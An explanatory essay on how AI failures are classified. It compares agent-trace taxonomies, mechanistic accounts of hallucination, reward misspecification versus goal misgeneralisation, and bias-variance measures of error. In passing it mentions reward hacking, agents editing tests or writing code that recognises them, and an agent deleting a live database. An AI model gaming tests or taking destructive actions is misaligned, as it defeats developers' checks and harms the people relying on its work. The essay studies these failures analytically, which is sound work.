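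Cemri and colleagues then gave the definitions to a language model to label more traces, 1,642 in all. The model agreed with the experts on 94 per cent of labels, with a kappa of 0.77. These figures imply that chance alone would produce about 74 per cent agreement, which is high because most traces show only a few of the 14 modes and "absent" is usually the right label. On systems not used to build the taxonomy, kappa was 0.79. Coders need the full trace, so they cannot apply MAST to a product whose developer keeps its traces private.

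Ashury-Tahan, Mai and colleagues (2026), in *ErrorMap and ErrorAtlas*, had a language model create the categories as well as apply them. Their method, ErrorMap, works on wrong answers to benchmark questions:

1. An analyst model receives the question, the wrong answer, any reference answer, and correct answers that other models gave. It lists what a correct solution requires, checks the wrong answer against each item, and writes a short label for the first major error.
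2. A model groups these labels into categories, one batch at a time, and revises the categories as new batches arrive.
3. A model assigns every error to a category. Steps 2 and 3 can then be repeated within a category to divide it further.

ErrorAtlas is a fixed list of 17 error categories drawn from about 7,000 failures by 83 models on 35 datasets. The most common category is "Logical Reasoning Error", followed by "Missing Required Element", which covers answers that leave out something the question asked for. On three benchmarks that are hard partly because they require reasoning, about 44 per cent of errors had little to do with reasoning and were problems such as miscalculation, miscounting or missing elements. A low score on such a benchmark is therefore weak evidence that a model reasons badly.

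The checks on ErrorAtlas are less convincing than those on MAST. Ashury-Tahan and colleagues showed a second language model errors, each with two labels, the assigned one and another drawn at random from the list, and it chose the assigned label 92 per cent of the time. Guessing would give 50 per cent, and the task is easy because a random alternative is usually a poor fit. If an error could plausibly be either "Logical Reasoning Error" or "Incomplete Reasoning", the other label would appear in only one test in 16.

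ErrorMap's results on one benchmark, MMLU-Pro, also showed similar proportions of errors in each category to an earlier manual analysis of GPT-4o's errors. Similar proportions do not establish that the two analyses classified individual errors the same way, because two coders can each put 40 per cent of errors under reasoning but choose different errors.

### Schemes for agents and compound systems

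A third approach is to plant the faults. Bi, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *Diagnosing with Insights*, took successful agent runs, inserted a known fault into each, and kept the ones that then failed. They could then check a diagnosis against the planted fault instead of another coder's opinion. Their taxonomy groups ten modes under reasoning, control flow and action.

GPT-5.1, the best language model tested as a judge on its own, identified the type of failure only 18.15 per cent of the time. Guessing among ten equally common modes would be right 10 per cent of the time. The paper's own tool, AgentScope, first converts the trace into a graph of steps and then tests for each mode separately. Its accuracy on the planted faults ranged from 28 to 54 per cent.

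These results look very different from MAST's kappa of 0.77, partly because the tasks differ and partly because a model can agree with experts without finding the cause, since both can settle on the most visible symptom. *MAESTRO* (2026), a test suite for agent teams, reports that failed runs often finish without an error message, and that language models given the same output and definitions can disagree about what failed. Because Bi and colleagues used their taxonomy to choose which faults to plant, their experiment cannot reveal failures that the taxonomy leaves out.

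Two of the modes match the two kinds of lapse in long inputs. "Insufficient Context" covers information missing from the input, and "Context Miss" covers information in the input that the agent overlooked. "Action Mismatch", in which an action contradicts the reasoning just before it, is close to a slip in carrying out a written plan.

The schemes also differ in which error they count when a run contains several. Suppose an agent misreads a date early on, corrects itself, and much later stops before sending the report. The Who&When dataset typically marks the first potential mistake, in this case the misread date. Bi and colleagues look for the failure that best explains the bad outcome, in this case stopping too soon. Two coders would need to use the same rule for their kappa to be a useful measure of agreement.

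In *Compound AI System Reliability*, Paul and Nandy (2026) classify failures in compound systems, which join a model to other components such as a search index and a set of tools. They collected 150 incident reports and sorted them into 23 failure modes according to the boundary between components where the failure began. Retrieval accounted for 25 per cent of incidents, generation for 21, tools for 19, orchestration (the software that directs the other components) for 19 and integration for 16.

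In one case, a company's system answered questions by first finding relevant documents, which it did by comparing embeddings (lists of numbers that represent meaning) of the documents and questions. A scheduled job switched the documents to a new embedding model but left the questions on the old one. The average similarity score fell from 0.78 to 0.41, but the index kept returning documents, and for nine days the language model wrote fluent answers from irrelevant material.

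A user would have called those answers hallucinations, and a coder who saw only the question and the answer might choose "Factual Error". Paul and Nandy's label, index drift, identifies the job that caused the problem. It also suggests raising an alarm when similarity falls below a threshold. The threshold they used in their tests, 0.62, would have caught this case.

Their evidence should be treated with some caution. The two coders reached a kappa of 0.84 only after two rounds of reconciliation, so the figure does not measure independent agreement. The sample also includes only incidents with a documented cause, which leaves out those that nobody could explain. At least one documented cause is doubtful. A threshold of 0.85 supposedly became 0.85000000000000001 when passed between two programming languages and then failed an equality test, but the standard number format in both languages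 stores those two values as the same number.

| Scheme | Material | Categories | Check |
|---|---|---|---|
| MAST | Full traces of agent teams | 14 | Kappa of 0.88 between people on 15 traces |
| ErrorAtlas | Wrong answers to benchmark questions | 17 | A second model preferred the assigned label to a random one 92% of the time |
| AgentScope | Agent traces with planted faults | 10 | 28–54% accuracy against the planted faults |
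| Component boundaries | Incident reports with a documented cause | 23 | Kappa of 0.84 after reconciliation |

### Mental words in the new names

Although these schemes start from machine records, many of their category names imply a mind. In MAST, agents "disobey" a specification, are "unaware" of when to stop, and engage in "information withholding". ErrorAtlas includes "Logical Reasoning Error" and "Specification Misinterpretation".

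Some of these words are harmless because coders can ignore them. In one of Cemri and colleagues' examples, a supervisor agent kept trying to log in with the wrong kind of username. The agent responsible for the phone had the correct format in its instructions but did not pass it on. Coders can agree that this happened, even though "withholding" suggests that the agent chose not to share the information. A label such as "did not pass on available information" would record the same facts.

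"Reasoning error" is harder to fix by renaming because it implies a cause for the answer. A coder can see an invalid step in the written reasoning, but that doesn't show that the step produced the wrong answer. By contrast, a coder can identify a "Unit Conversion Error" by redoing the calculation.

A heading can also mislead developers about where a fault lies. Bi and colleagues file "Insufficient Context" under reasoning, although the fault often lies in the scaffolding that assembled the input. A developer who reads only the totals could spend months improving the model's reasoning when the missing information never reached the model. Paul and Nandy cite a study that traced 45.7 per cent of 705 user-reported failures with open models to the surrounding environment and infrastructure rather than to a defect in the model.

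### A familiar name and a missing fact

A trace can show that an answer is false but not how the network produced it. Lindsey and colleagues, who found Claude 3.5 Haiku planning a rhyme, also identified one way the model comes to give false answers about people.

When someone asks Haiku about a person, features that lead it to decline are active by default. If the name is familiar, features that respond to known entities suppress the default ones, and the model answers. For example, it answers "basketball" when asked which sport Michael Jordan plays, but declines when asked the same about Michael Batkin, an invented name. When the researchers activated the known-entity features for Batkin, the model made up an answer, which is good evidence that these features control whether it answers.

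The same arrangement can fail without any interference. When asked to name a paper by Andrej Karpathy, a well-known AI researcher, Haiku named a famous paper that he did not write. Lindsey and colleagues attribute this to the model recognising his name, which was enough to suppress the default even though the model did not know what he had written.

This would divide "hallucination" by cause, and the divisions would be testable. If the diagnosis is right, strengthening the default to decline and steering the network towards stored knowledge should affect different errors differently:

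| What happened inside | If researchers strengthen the default to decline | If they steer towards stored knowledge |
|---|---|---|
| The name is familiar but the fact is missing | The model says it doesn't know, which is correct | There is no right answer to bring out |
| The fact is present but another answer wins | The model declines, and a fact it has goes unused | The right answer may appear |
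| The model learned a falsehood | The model declines | The falsehood may return |

The middle row corresponds to errors made despite knowledge, which Simhi, Gekhman and colleagues reduced by steering. The table is a prediction, and nobody has sorted a large set of false answers this way.

Researchers have analyzed few failures this way. Lindsey and colleagues found that the method fell short on most of the prompts they tried, and those prompts were far shorter than an agent run with hundreds of steps. The method's features come from a second network that imitates the original, so an explanation can be true of the imitation but not of the original. This is why it matters to test explanations by intervening on the original.

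The result of an intervention can also depend on its strength. *entity recognition feature steering in gemma 2 2b*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, describes steering a small Google model towards answers in Arabic. On a prompt about Jordan, the circuit worked at normal strength but failed at double, while on a prompt about the Eiffel Tower it still worked at double. At three times the strength and above, the output included German, Spanish, Polish and Dutch words. A failed intervention may therefore mean that the diagnosis is wrong, or only that the intervention was too strong.

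An incident database could include a field for mechanism, but for the foreseeable future nearly every entry would be "unknown".

### The wrong reward or the wrong lesson

A developer who trains the next version of a model needs to know where a bad behaviour came from. The objective may have been wrongly specified, so that training rewarded something other than what the developer wanted. Reward hacking during training exploits such an objective. The cause may instead be goal misgeneralisation, in which the reward is correct but the system learns to pursue something that coincided with the rewarded goal during training, and continues to pursue it competently when the two no longer coincide.

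In 2022, Langosco and colleagues demonstrated goal misgeneralisation with CoinRun, a video game in which a character runs and jumps past obstacles to reach a coin. They trained an agent by rewarding it for getting the coin, which was always at the far right of the level. When they moved the coin, the agent still avoided the obstacles skilfully but often ran past the coin to the right-hand end. Placing the coin at random in a small share of the training levels reduced the problem.

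Suppose the designers had rewarded the agent for reaching the right-hand end, as a convenient substitute for getting the coin. It would run past the coin in the same way, and the two traces could be identical. To tell the two failures apart, an investigator can score the bad run with the reward used in training. If it scores well, the reward was wrong and the designers should change it. If it scores badly, as it did for Langosco and colleagues' agent, the reward was right and the agent needs more varied levels.

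Shah and colleagues at DeepMind described a similar case with a language model in the same year. They gave the model, Gopher, worked examples in which it had to ask for the values of unknown letters before doing a sum. Every example contained two unknowns. When given 6 + 2, which has no unknowns, Gopher still asked what 6 was. It had learned to ask questions before every answer, although the designers meant it to ask only when a value was missing.

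Applying the distinction requires evidence that developers seldom publish, including the reward, the training tasks and some record of what they intended. It is also harder to apply to a commercial language model than to CoinRun, because such a model is trained in several stages with different objectives, and a behaviour may depend on more than one of them. "Goal" is also a mental term, but in these two cases an investigator can replace it with an observation of which feature the behaviour follows when the coin and the end of the level are in different places.

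### One error repeated or many scattered

An observer can classify errors without any theory of their cause by running the same task many times. In *Human Error*, Reason illustrated this with the targets of two riflemen. One scattered his shots widely around the centre (variable error), and the other grouped his tightly but away from the centre (constant error). The tight group suggests a single correctable cause, such as misaligned sights, and lets the observer predict where the next shot will land.

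Hägele, Gema and colleagues (2026), in *The Hot Mess of AI*, applied the statistical version of this distinction to language models. They divide a model's error on a task into two parts:

error = bias² + variance

Bias measures how far the model's average answer is from the correct one, and variance measures how much individual answers differ from that average. Statisticians usually estimate these by retraining a model several times. Hägele and colleagues instead keep one model and rerun it, varying the random choices in its output and, on some tests, the examples in its prompt. Their main measure, which they call error-incoherence, is the share of total error that comes from variance:

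error-incoherence = total variance / total error

A value of 0 means the model always errs in the same way, and a value of 1 means all of its error is inconsistent.

Suppose a model answers a multiple-choice question 100 times. The correct option is A, and the model chooses it 40 times. In one case, all 60 wrong answers are B. In the other, they are split equally among B, C and D. One version of the calculation, based on the Brier score, writes each answer as four numbers, with 1 for the chosen option and 0 for the others, and adds up the squared differences from the correct answer. A wrong answer scores 2 and a right one 0, so the average error is 0.6 × 2 = 1.2 in both cases.

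When the wrong answers are all alike, the average answer is (0.4, 0.6, 0, 0). Its squared distance from the correct answer, (1, 0, 0, 0), is 0.6² + 0.6² = 0.72. When they are scattered, the average is (0.4, 0.2, 0.2, 0.2) and the distance is 0.6² + 3 × 0.2² = 0.48. The rest of the error is variance:

| | Bias² | Variance | Error-incoherence | Most common answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 60 wrong answers, all B | 0.72 | 0.48 | 0.40 | B, which is wrong |
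| 60 wrong answers, 20 each for B, C and D | 0.48 | 0.72 | 0.60 | A, which is right |

Some variance remains in the top row because the model switches between A and B. Accuracy is 40 per cent in both rows, but the remedy differs. Taking the most common of many answers would eliminate the scattered errors but make the top row worse, since the user would get B every time.

### Do longer tasks produce more scattered errors?

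Hägele and colleagues tested Claude Sonnet 4, o3-mini, o4-mini and the Qwen3 family on science questions, general knowledge, programming tasks and questions about AI safety, usually running each item at least 30 times. When the models reasoned longer or took more actions, variance made up a larger share of their error.

Hard questions need more reasoning, so difficulty might explain why longer runs are more incoherent. To check this, the researchers split the runs of each item at the median length. The longer runs were still clearly more incoherent, although accuracy was about the same. But setting a higher reasoning budget slightly reduced incoherence for most models. Length itself is therefore not the problem, though an unusually long run may be a sign that the model's reasoning has gone off track.

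Larger Qwen3 models made fewer errors overall. Their remaining errors were more consistent on easy questions but tended to be less consistent on the hardest ones, though that trend was noisy. The researchers also trained small networks to imitate a program that moves step by step towards the lowest point of a curved surface. As the networks grew, bias fell faster than variance, so they learned to aim for the lowest point sooner than they learned to reach it reliably.

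Combining several answers reduced variance in proportion to their number, as theory predicts, but left bias unchanged. This remedy works only before an agent does something irreversible, such as deleting a database.

Hägele and colleagues conclude that failures of advanced AI on complex tasks will often resemble industrial accidents more than the steady pursuit of a wrong goal. Their results support this less firmly than their measurements support the trend with length. They believe that none of their tasks had a badly specified reward, and they divide bias itself into two parts:

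bias = (average behaviour − training objective) + (training objective − intended objective)

A CoinRun agent's error would fall in the first part. The second part is the wrongly specified objective, and tasks that leave it out cannot show how large it is in other tasks. Hägele and colleagues expect it to dominate where objectives are poorly specified, because more capable models will reduce the other sources of error.

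A model can also be biased without pursuing a goal. If it learned a wrong date from its training text, it will repeat that date every time. An agent could also pursue one bad goal by different means, such as editing the tests in one run and writing code that recognises them in another. Those runs may look consistent if the researcher records which tests the code passes, but they look inconsistent if she records which files the agent changed. Anyone who reports incoherence therefore has to say which features of the runs they compared.

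Classifying failures by how much they vary across repeated runs suits machines better than people in one respect. A rifleman fires his second shot knowing where the first one went, whereas an investigator can reset a model and give it exactly the same input 100 times. But variance can only be measured across a set of runs, so a single incident can't be classified this way without reruns. For an agent, the reruns also require a safe copy of the environment as it was before the failure.

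### One false answer classified four ways

Haiku's answer about Karpathy is one of the few failures for which at least some evidence exists on more than one basis. The PocketOS deletion is more typical of what a database receives:

| Basis | Haiku's answer about Karpathy | The PocketOS deletion |
|---|---|---|
| Trace | "Factual Error" in ErrorAtlas | "Insufficient Context" if nothing in the input showed that the volume was live, or "Context Miss" if something did and the agent overlooked it |
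| Mechanism | A familiar name suppressed the default to decline | Unknown |
| Origin in training | Unknown, with two plausible explanations | Unknown |
| Statistical form | Constant if reruns name the same paper, variable if they name different ones | Unknown without reruns in a copy of the environment |

One explanation for the origin of Haiku's error is that training rewarded a confident guess over "I don't know", which would be a wrongly specified objective. The other is that the model learned to respond to familiarity, much as in the example of the coin at the end of the level. If training rewarded the model for answering about people it knew and declining about people it didn't, it would usually have had facts about the people whose names were familiar, so it could have learned to answer whenever it recognized a name. Karpathy is a case where the model recognizes the name but lacks the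 facts. Anthropic could investigate by training a copy of the model on more questions about famous people whose answers it lacks, and rewarding "I don't know". If the copy gave fewer false answers about other famous people, that would support the second explanation. The experiment would need a control group, because a change in how often training rewards guessing could have the same effect.

The four entries for Haiku are compatible. Someone using the model can see from "Factual Error" that its answers need checking, and a researcher can use the mechanism to decide which features to monitor. A developer could use the statistical form to judge whether asking several times would help.

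### What happens when the architecture changes

Reason's categories have lasted for decades because human cognition has stayed much the same. AI systems change every few months, so a taxonomy tied to their parts may not last long. MAST already shows signs of this. *Why Do Agent Teams Fail Across Boundaries?* (2026) studies agents that work for different people and keep their information private, whereas the teams MAST was based on shared a workspace. Three of MAST's 14 failure modes (repeated steps, lost conversation history and conversation resets) do not arise in the new setting because they presuppose a shared process. Some of the new failures also have no equivalent in MAST, such as an agent never discovering that another one has the ability it needs.

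Whether an action counts as a failure can depend on the setting. Withholding information is an error in a team with one employer, but an agent negotiating for a customer may be obliged to do it, and would fail by telling the other side everything.

The mix of failures also depends on the system's design. *Ask Your Advisor* (2026) used MAST to analyse agents that can consult a stronger model. On programming tasks, ignoring the advice became a notable cause of failure when something other than the agent decided when it should consult. Several of MAST's modes can occur only when agents communicate, so an agent working alone will never show them, and their absence from its totals does not mean it is better at using advice.

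When a new failure does not fit, coders may stretch an old category. *Coordination as an Architectural Layer for LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) describes agents that had to agree on a forecast and settled near a midpoint. It finds no clean match in MAST and chooses mode 2.4 as the closest, describing that mode as agents converging on different interpretations of the same target. However, MAST defines mode 2.4 as information withholding, so anyone who later counts cases of 2.4 across papers will be combining different kinds of failure.

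Ashury-Tahan and colleagues plan to revise ErrorAtlas as new models and benchmarks appear. Regular updates can keep the classification current, but they can also make error counts harder to compare between editions. If a new edition splits "Logical Reasoning Error" in two, the count under the old name will fall even if models reason no better.

The best reply to this objection is to keep the four bases as separate fields, as the MIT repository does with entity, intent and timing. Suppose a taxonomy has 14 trace modes, three mechanisms, two origins and two statistical forms. A single combined list would need 14 × 3 × 2 × 2 = 168 categories, while separate fields need only 21 options. If a new architecture makes three trace modes obsolete, 36 categories disappear from the combined list, but only three options from the separate fields. The other three fields stay comparable with earlier years.

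The parts of such a classification should go out of date at different rates. The mechanisms behind failures may change with every new model, and the failure modes found in agent traces may change with every new way of organising agents. The distinction between developers rewarding the wrong thing and a system learning the wrong lesson should hold for as long as developers train systems by rewarding them. The distinction between constant and variable error predates AI and applies to any task that someone can repeat.

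Coders still need judgement when the fields are separate. The fields are not fully independent, since a failure in a search index has no mechanism inside the language model and may have no origin in its training, so coders need a "does not apply" option as well as "unknown". More fields also lead to more blanks, as happened with permissions and safeguards in the Agent Incident Registry. Sorting old failures under a revised list of trace modes requires the original traces, which the developer may have deleted after 30 days.
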